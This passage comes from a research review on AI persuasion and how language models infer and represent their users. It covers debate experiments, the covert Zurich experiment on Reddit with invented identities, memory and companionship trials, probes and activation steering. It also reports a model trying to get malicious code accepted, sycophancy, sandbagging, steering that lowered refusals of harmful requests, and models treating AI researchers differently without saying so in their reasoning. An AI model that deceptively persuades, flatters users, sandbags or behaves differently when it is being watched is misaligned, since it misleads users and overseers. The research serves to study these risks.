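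The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 7 points, and their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6. The loss was mainly one of information, as the researchers had predicted, but participants also felt less understood.

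Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims lowered this figure to 75%, so false claims seem to help as well. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

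The number of claims doesn't explain one comparison so well. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to only four or five. The slower AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have made up for the difference, perhaps by choosing better arguments or fitting them better to the person. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slower AI in their analysis, they estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07).

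In 71% of conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones and 6.0 points less persuasive than AI's. This suggests that understanding the person isn't the key to persuasion, but the humans chose their own approach and might have started listening more when somebody was hard to persuade.

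The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI used the same strategy with everyone, explaining what an individual donation achieves. It may still have adapted the details to each donor, but it didn't need a different strategy for each kind of person to outperform the professionals.

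Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up 5 to 10 months after the conversations about policy, 2,782 participants rated their views again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

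### How volume could replace targeting

A persuader who doesn't know which argument will work can try a lot of them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 40 possible arguments for the sugar tax and that 4 of them would move the nurse. A persuader who knows which 4 needs to make only one argument. A persuader who knows nothing about her picks n different arguments at random. The chance of including at least one of the 4 is

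1 − C(36, n)/C(40, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three arguments, this is 1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38) = 28%.

| Arguments made | Chance that at least one would move her | Gain from knowing which to use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 72 points |
| 12 | 78% | 22 points |
| 25 | 98.5% | 1.5 points |
| 37 | 100% | 0 |

Knowing about the nurse therefore helps a persuader a lot if it has room for only three arguments, but hardly at all if it has room for 25. That would fit the larger gain from personal facts in the short debates with GPT-4.

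The illustration's assumptions favor volume. An argument may take several claims to make, so 37 claims may amount to fewer than 37 arguments. The calculation also assumes that the arguments that don't persuade her do no harm, but someone who gets 25 arguments in a row may stop reading or decide that the weak ones discredit the rest.

The number of possible arguments matters too. If only 4 arguments in 400 would move a person, 25 random ones would include at least one of those 4 only 23% of the time. Conspiracy theories may be more like this, with few arguments that would work on a given person. Somebody who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and most other facts about the Apollo program won't help. This might be why 15 general facts persuaded people so little in the assassination experiments, while lots of facts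 worked well on ordinary policy questions. If this speculative explanation is right, blinding a model has a larger effect on some topics than on others.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention finding the right argument as only one possible explanation for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each additional claim might also persuade everyone a little, or people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In those two cases, the persuader doesn't need to find an argument that suits the listener. Their data can't distinguish between these three explanations.

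Long, fast replies may also leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the AI retained 14% of its effect at the follow-up, and the humans retained 5%. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although both remaining effects were small and imprecise.

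### Do people argue back less against an AI?

Some of an AI's persuasiveness may come from how people behave toward it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

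Tomaino thinks this is because people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it can't really hold opinions or that its position is fixed in advance.

Experiments on factual beliefs haven't found the same advantage. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that describing an AI as a human expert, or making it sound more human, made it less persuasive. People may argue back less against an AI on questions of taste, because it has no tastes of its own, but still defend a factual belief against anyone. Or participants may have deferred to the supposed human expert for other reasons, which would hide any such advantage.

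How much an AI persuades people also varies with how they view it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three-round conversations, it persuaded people less if they saw it as politically biased. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the effect of dialogues about conspiracy theories was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. The effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

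Differences in how much participants argued back might explain part of the tie with the coached debaters. Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one. If they thought it was a person, they may have argued back more, making it less persuasive for a reason unrelated to the number of facts it gave. This is hard to check because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought they were talking to.

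Blinding a model to its audience wouldn't remove an advantage that comes from people arguing back less. People who don't argue back also raise fewer objections, which gives the model less information for tailoring its replies to them.

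## Field studies and multi-day studies of personalized systems

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than an hour, and the participants knew that researchers were studying them. Outside experiments, people may not realize that they're talking to a machine, and they may talk to the same chatbot every day for years. The chatbot can build up a long memory of them, and they may come to trust it. If the retired nurse has asked a chatbot about her blood pressure for a year, she may listen to it about the sugar tax more readily than she would to a stranger.

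Any of this could make audience modeling more powerful. People can't adjust for a profile they don't know about, and a year of conversations may contain reasons that wouldn't come up in seven turns. But a chatbot that remembers too much might seem intrusive, and people outside experiments are free to ignore it. Only a few studies have tested these possibilities.

### The Reddit experiment

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta", which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

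Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the replies, which they assigned to posts at random. For the generic version, the AI read only the title and text of the post. For the personalized version, another model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third version came from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. In every version, the AI drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content.

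| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on the community's comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

All three versions far outperformed ordinary users, but personalized replies beat generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split evenly, each version had about 160, and the difference is about two deltas. The 95% interval for the gain from personalization would then run from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large gain.

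Users of r/ChangeMyView explain why they hold their view, so even the AI without a profile of them could respond to their reasons, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The version trained on successful comments did about half as well as the generic version. This may be because imitating what a community has rewarded is a poor way to persuade its members, or because this version used a single model while the other two drew on three.

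Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about who was writing. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label all 1,532 of them. By its labels, 43% claimed a personal identity or background and 65% appealed to personal experience. A persuader can invent a moving experience without knowing anything about the reader, although a profile could help it choose one.

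The archive doesn't show which version each comment belonged to, so it's impossible to check whether the personalized replies used more fitting identities or made much use of the inferred traits at all. Jaidka and Ahmed also found "identity targeting" in 46% of comments, but their measure is so broad that one of their examples counts because it mentions teenagers.

### Why the researchers didn't publish, and what the draft is worth

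The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. In their announcement, archived in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), the moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and compiled personal data about users. They also said that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without consulting it.

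The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two outside critics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the study had harmed the forum because users might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

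The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then banned the accounts and issued legal demands. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

The unpublished result still provides some evidence, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and assigned the versions at random, and anyone can read the comments. But outsiders can't check the analysis, and nobody can ethically repeat the experiment.

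The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded 583 that were later deleted. This may have inflated the AI's success rate, since people who delete a post may be less likely to have changed their minds. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's overall success rate would be about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. Another problem, raised in Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, is that the study had no controls for bots, which may have awarded some of the deltas.

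A delta is also given publicly and doesn't measure private opinion, and users of this forum have asked to hear opposing views. So the draft is fairly good evidence that undisclosed AI can write replies that such users reward. It would be weak evidence about personalization even if it had appeared in a journal, because the interval for personalization's effect includes both a substantial loss and a gain of more than half.

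### Five days of relationship advice

The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is much better evidence about memory and profiles. The 992 participants talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The chatbot had a summary of their intake survey (the survey group), summaries of their earlier conversations (the memory group) or neither (the control group).

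The table shows differences from the control group as Cohen's d, the difference divided by a standard deviation. For daily ratings, Akbulut and colleagues used a standard deviation that leaves out stable differences between people, which makes those values look larger than they usually would.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How personalized the chatbot seemed | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
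| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |

\* Statistically significant (P < 0.05).

Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness rose over the week in all three groups at about the same rate, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. If these feelings make people easier to persuade, a chatbot can apparently produce that effect without remembering its users.

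The suggestions came from a test at the end of the study. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household item and could accept ideas from the AI, some of which were impossible. Akbulut and colleagues led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Personalization didn't make people accept more impossible ideas. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the control group, on average (P = 0.027). This result was exploratory and not corrected for the number of outcomes tested, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it isn't obviously bad, since people who accept more plausible ideas but no more impossible ones haven't become gullible.

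On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to accept and act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know about them before they had built any rapport. That can't explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories yet. The researchers also note that both personalized chatbots had instructions on how to personalize, which may have changed how they gave advice. Since willingness was lower by a similar amount in both groups, the instructions seem a more likely cause than the information about users.

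Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. It rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, and by the fifth day the initial gap between them had closed by an estimated one half or so. The memory group's gap with the control group had closed by only about a quarter, by the same estimates, and its rise was not significantly faster than the control group's.

Memory may have affected what people told the chatbot. The number of personal disclosures per conversation grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although people in the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. Over the whole week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.052). If the effect is real, a chatbot with memory would gradually have more personal facts to store, and deleting its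 memory would both erase those facts and lead people to share fewer new ones.

The study provides little evidence about political persuasion, because the chatbot wasn't arguing for a position and participants had asked for advice. It does test whether people are more receptive to a chatbot that knows about them, and over five days they mostly weren't more receptive.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

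In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied both a chatbot's memory and its friendliness in a longer trial. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model act more like a friend or more like a tool. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about UK policy. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for a randomly chosen group of participants.

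Participants noticed the memory, rating how much the chatbot remembered at 83.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 points for the friendlier personality. The friendlier personality also raised feelings of being understood by 10.3 points and reliance on the chatbot by 2.7.

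A friendly manner can make a chatbot seem personalized even when it isn't. When the chatbot had no memory, participants rated the friendlier versions 13.2 points more personalized than the colder ones. A developer who withholds user information from a model but keeps its warm manner may therefore leave users feeling about as understood as before.

The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But attachment grew, with participants reporting more sadness each week at the end of their conversations. Kirk and colleagues didn't report whether any of this made people easier to persuade.

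### Sales agents

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a randomized test of Javo, a sales agent trained on commercial conversations, across 100 websites in 14 industries. It compares revenue per visitor with and without the agent. It also compares Javo with each site's human chat staff and with a leading general-purpose model given the same interface, product catalog and instructions. These comparisons can show whether an agent sells more and whether special training helps, but they can't isolate the effect of audience modeling, because an agent can adapt to whatever a visitor types.

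More sales wouldn't necessarily mean more persuasion. A shoe shop's chatbot that knows a customer's size and budget will probably sell more shoes, mostly by finding a pair that fits. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) similarly argues that a model's value to a business depends on whether it can carry out a sales process that suits the buyer, since its ability to write persuasive text is no longer in question. Pushing too hard for a sale can also reduce sales. The same paper cites work by Yang and colleagues (2023) on the commercial penalty when people see an agent as single-mindedly maximizing profit.

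In a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, which *Selling in the Wild* describes, undisclosed chatbots generated as many purchases as proficient human workers. When the chatbots disclosed before the conversation that they were chatbots, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. No experiment on personalization has found an effect close to this size. The drop would probably be smaller now, because people have much more experience of talking to machines and the machines are much better. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found no such penalty for disclosure in their dialogues about conspiracy theories.

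Evidence of this kind is scarcer still for advertising inside chatbots and for companion apps. Most use of AI for companionship or emotional support takes place outside companion apps. A third of the participants in the four-week trial had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and Kirk and colleagues found that most of this group had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

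### Where is all the persuasion?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds very little sign of AI influence in elections, even though AI beats champion debaters. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

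The election results are weak evidence because a party that expects to lose may spend more on advertising, and many other things can swing an election by four points. In addition, most of the spending went to advertisements, whereas the large effects in experiments came from conversations.

The figures on attention are more convincing. According to Tadepalli, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from only 1.7% of them. If each voter who replied moved by 3 points, as in the more successful conversations about the 2024 presidential candidates, the average effect on everyone the campaign texted would be about 0.05 points (0.017 × 3). Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, or about 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

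The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including that cost, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but not transformative. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) concludes that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses that this is hard to know.

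The main reply is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical lie told in the same helpful, authoritative form as everything else an AI tells people, so they never think to check it. Personalization makes detection harder, because each user sees only their own answer and has nothing to compare it with. The Reddit experiment is a real example. According to the draft, in four months no forum user raised concerns that AI had written the comments, although Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules. The public found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment.

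Most people never see some attempts at influence. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups that used it to recruit. In one of the institute's own tests, a model assigned a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute notes that such cases don't show how effective the influence is.

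The reply explains why observers might miss an effect, but it isn't evidence of one. A randomized experiment can detect influence that its targets don't notice, and Kalla's eight-week test of covert arguments found very little influence. But it tested only one way of slipping arguments into ordinary chats, and users may trust a chatbot they have relied on for years more than one they've used for eight weeks. *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than brief contact with strangers does, so an AI could have a large effect without superhuman skill if people spent enough time with it.

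However, time and personalization are separate causes. In the DeepMind study, people grew closer to a chatbot with no memory of previous days just as fast as to one with that memory. Chatbot companies are best placed to find out whether that would still be true after several years. They could switch off memory for a random group of users and compare what the two groups buy or come to believe.

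## Measurements of what language models infer about their users

A chatbot may infer things about its user from her messages, even without a profile or memory of her. Researchers can look for these inferences in the model's output or its internal activity.

### Guessing facts about a writer

Attribute inference means working out personal facts, such as age or location, from text that may never state them. If the retired nurse mentions that she qualified the year Nixon resigned, a model can work out that she is probably in her seventies. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers put a person's writing into a prompt that asks for a list of attributes, then count how many the model gets right.

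In an early test in 2023, Staab and colleagues had language models infer eight attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. *SPARC* (2026) reports that they showed models can infer personal information without having memorized the text in training.

Newer models still infer some attributes much less accurately than others. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on facts about chatbot users. When the model had to infer the facts, it scored high on current residence in about 67% of cases but on family composition in only 45%. Even when the prompts expressed the facts, it scored high on place of origin only half the time. Stereotypes can also mislead models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case in which six frontier models misjudged the age of an author who didn't fit the stereotype.

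Models can identify some users from their writing, rather than only inferring their attributes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users and the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. But another model, Opus 5.5, named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing. A model may therefore be able to draw on existing information about a newspaper columnist without being given a profile, but it probably can't do this for a nurse.

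### Reading a user model with a linear probe

A model may also form an estimate of its user without ever writing it down. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such an estimate in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 4,096 of these numbers for each position in the text at every layer. To look for a user's education, researchers do the following:

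1. They collect conversations with users whose education they know, or have another model play such users.
2. They run each conversation through the model and save the activations at one layer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) first adds an unfinished sentence beginning "I think", so that the model is about to state the attribute.
3. They fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high when the activations h come from a conversation with a college graduate, and low otherwise.
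4. They test the classifier on conversations it has not seen, and repeat the process for other layers.

Chen and colleagues used this method in 2024 to read a chatbot's estimates of its user, with 94% to 98% accuracy on role-played users. Their dashboard showed the estimates beside the chat and let the user change them. In a study with 19 people, the estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns.

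Accuracy on real people seems to depend heavily on what they write. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), applied probes trained on role-played chats to comments by real Reddit users and identified the writer's gender with 89.5% accuracy. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), used a more elaborate decoder for Llama 3.1 8B on real chatbot conversations and got only 61%, compared with 56% from asking the model directly. People may reveal less about themselves when asking a chatbot for something than when talking to other people, but the studies also used different methods.

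### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe can score well just because the attribute is obvious from the user's words. If a role-played user keeps mentioning her grandchildren, almost any classifier will label her as old, whether or not the chatbot has inferred her age.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the text alone. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The useful quantity is how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

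(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 80%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scores 90%, the probe covers half of the gap. On the conversations Chen and colleagues used in 2024, a classifier that looked only at short sequences in the text scored 92% to 98%. The probes did no better, within the margin of error. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user's attributes, because the role-played users revealed so much about those attributes in their messages.

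Artificial cues also make poor training data. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. They scored about 0.4 when tested on recovering the model's own beliefs about the user in natural conversations. Probes trained on beliefs from natural conversations reached about 0.7.

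A model may represent an attribute of its user without using it, so decoding the attribute from the model's activations doesn't establish that it affects the answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes correctly identified whether a message was signed with a man's or a woman's name about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the name had no effect on the model's answers. Probes identified gender-associated phrasing with over 97% accuracy, and this phrasing did change the answers.

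### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether a model uses an estimate, researchers can change the estimate and leave the conversation alone. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the size of the change. If the answers shift as expected, and a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect, the representation probably influences the answers.

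Chen and colleagues tried this on 120 user requests in a 2025 follow-up. Editing the model's estimate of the user had the same effects as stating the information in the prompt. As they raised the estimate of socioeconomic status, the model suggested more and more expensive items. This is much better evidence of a user model than the probe scores are, because the user's words stayed the same.

Holmov and colleagues use a stricter method. After a real conversation, they give a model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, apply a learned conversion, and add the result to the activations of a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They train the compression and conversion until the second copy assigns nearly the same probabilities as the first. The 128 numbers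 must therefore contain what the first copy inferred about the user.

Editing these numbers in Llama 3.1 8B changed 78% of its answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for editing the raw activations and 13% for a random edit. The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed 37% of answers about other attributes.

The edits also changed the model's behavior. When an edit made the user seem well-intentioned, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, although the requests were the same. Changing the user's apparent gender had no more effect than a random edit.

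Only about a fifth of the user representation that Holmov and colleagues recovered was specific to the individual, and the rest was common to all users. The average representation described a default user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with little confidence about most of these traits. This resembles how speakers in Bell's account imagine a typical listener and adjust when they learn more. But the three models in the study had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might form a much more detailed picture.

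### When answers shift with the user

Researchers can also vary the cues in a conversation and see whether the answers change. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, created pairs of dialogues on the same subject. One dialogue in each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age, such as through a mention of Kwanzaa, and the other contained neutral remarks. Both ended with a request for five movies.

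Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models tested, but hints that the user was White shifted none, perhaps because the models already assumed the user was White. Where hints had an effect, larger differences in recommendations between two dialogues usually came with larger differences in the models' activations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The combined effect of hints about two traits was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

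A user's identity can affect how a model responds even when it has nothing to do with the task. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 real or invented users. With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its own stated choices. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, it was 5.0 points less confident, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported less confidence to her than to ordinary users.

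In the main experiment, the models' visible reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in only 0.84% of cases. So a developer who tells a model to ignore the user's identity can't confirm that it did so just by reading its reasoning. The people most likely to test a model may also see slightly different behavior from everyone else. However, none of these tasks measured persuasion, and most of the average effects were small.

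### Telling users what they seem to believe

Sycophancy means telling users what they appear to believe or want to hear. Choi and colleagues treat it as a product of user modeling, since a model has to estimate a user's opinion before matching it. If the nurse says that the sugar tax is unfair, a sycophantic model agrees with her, but it tells a supporter of the tax that it is fair. Agreeing with the nurse could make her more certain of her own position, but it wouldn't win her over to a campaign's.

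Chen and colleagues mention a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model may give worse answers to users who seem less educated. In that case, blinding the model to users' education could make it a better tutor.

Memory could make sycophancy worse by giving the model more evidence about the user's opinions. It should add little when she has just stated her view, for the same reason that a profile adds little to a conversation about politics. The risk is probably greater on questions where she hasn't given a view, because a model with her politics in memory can predict which answer she would like. A long conversation could have the same effect without any stored memory. To test this, researchers could ask a model the same question with the user's own history, with a stranger's history of the same length, and with no history. Comparing the two histories would show whether the model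 was responding to information about the user or just to a longer prompt.

A tutor estimates a child's beliefs to correct mistakes, whereas a sycophantic model would use the same estimate to agree with the child. As a rule of thumb, Choi and colleagues suggest judging personalization by whether a fully informed user would endorse it.

### Persuading simulated people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model try to persuade another. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on debates from r/ChangeMyView, requests for psychological help and everyday favors, such as a lift to the airport. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the person being persuaded, following a detailed profile. It then judged each conversation on a nine-point scale, including how much that person had changed their mind.

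Giving the persuader the client's profile raised this score by 18% on average. For two of the models, Han and colleagues also tried a profile as unlike the client's as possible, which simulates false targeting, and one that another model had inferred from the conversation.

| What the persuader had | Score with Qwen3-8B | Score with DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| The client's true profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |
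| A very different profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| A profile inferred by a specially trained model | 4.26 | 5.05 |

Only accurate profiles helped much, so the fit between argument and client mattered in the simulation. The inferred profiles produced 28% of the true profile's gain for Qwen and 70% for DeepSeek. It's hard to say how accurate the inferred profiles were, because they scored about 50 out of 100 on the similarity measure, while the deliberately unsuitable profiles scored 43 to 48.

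These results can't establish an effect on people, because the setup builds in much of the advantage of having a profile. The client model is instructed to behave like its profile, so a persuader with the same profile already knows much of what shapes the client's replies. The nurse has no such instructions, and she may change her mind for reasons that no profile contains. Because the same model is both client and judge, an argument that happens to suit DeepSeek can both persuade the client and score well with the judge. The score also measures how a model continues a conversation, not whether a person's opinion has changed.

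Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients with real people. Five participants described themselves and held 50 conversations with a persuader, which also talked with simulated versions of them. Scores for the real and simulated conversations correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50, and the same AI judge scored both.

Another check used real Reddit debates and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than guessing). The AUC was 0.96 when the judge scored the real dialogues. When the simulated client wrote the person's last reply instead, the AUC fell to 0.67 with a profile and 0.61 without one. The drop shows that the simulated client predicted people's reactions poorly, although the judge could assess their real replies well.

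### Predicting persuasion from a person's history

Reddit histories offer a less artificial test of how much a person's past reveals about what will persuade them. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, predicted which replies on r/ChangeMyView would earn a delta, which users award to replies that change their view. Their system reads a user's post and generates a question about that user, such as whether they value individual autonomy over collective benefit in healthcare. It then searches the user's earlier posts and comments for relevant entries and summarizes them as a profile, which a model uses to make the prediction.

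When Llama 3.3 70B made the predictions, the profiles raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 but AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68. F1 can improve just because a model becomes more willing to predict a delta, so AUC better measures whether it can tell persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones. By that measure, most of the model's predictive ability came from the post and the reply, and the person's history added little, even though an average of 784 earlier posts and comments were available. With GPT-4o mini, the profiles slightly lowered AUC, from 0.64 to 0.63.

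The most useful profiles depended on the topic of the post and on which model made the prediction. Park and colleagues conclude that static attributes are a poor basis for this task, which fits the weak results from telling persuaders a person's age and party. Their study doesn't show that tailored replies would earn more deltas, because Reddit users chose which posts to answer and the researchers only predicted the outcomes.

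### Does one user model serve both teaching and persuasion?

None of these measurements shows whether a model uses the same internal representation of a user for teaching and persuasion. If it does, a developer who damages that representation to make the model less persuasive will also make it a worse teacher.

A direct test would replace the model's representation of each user with that of its default user. Some participants, chosen at random, would discuss a sugar tax with the edited model, and others would take a fractions lesson from it. Comparing both groups with people who used the unedited model would show what share of its persuasion and teaching was lost. Other participants would use a model with a random edit of the same size, to check whether any change to the activations makes the model worse at everything.

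Holmov and colleagues come close, because they edit a single representation of the user and observe how the edit affects different kinds of output. Their 13 attributes include several that could matter to both tutors and persuaders, such as how sophisticated the user's reasoning is, what kind of evidence they prefer and how much they trust AI. But the researchers measured changes in the model's beliefs, refusals and recommendations, not whether people learned anything or changed their minds.

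Their results also suggest that the two uses could be difficult to separate. The directions for making a user seem more trusting, more tolerant of errors, friendlier and better-intentioned were almost the same, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. An edit that made a user seem less trusting, perhaps to stop a persuader exploiting that trust, would probably also make her seem more hostile. Some of this overlap may come from the data, since over half the conversations were adversarial prompts, in which distrust, hostility and bad intentions are likely to occur together.

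None of the 13 attributes records that the child adds denominators or that the nurse worries about poor families. The persuasion experiments suggest that reasons like the nurse's matter more than traits, so a test limited to traits could miss most of what matters in the user model. Choi and colleagues' decoder answers open-ended questions about the user, and their definition of an attribute includes whether someone knows a particular fact. The decoder could therefore be a better starting point, if it can identify a misconception or an objection as well as it identifies nationality.

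## Classroom and tutoring trials: what learner modeling adds

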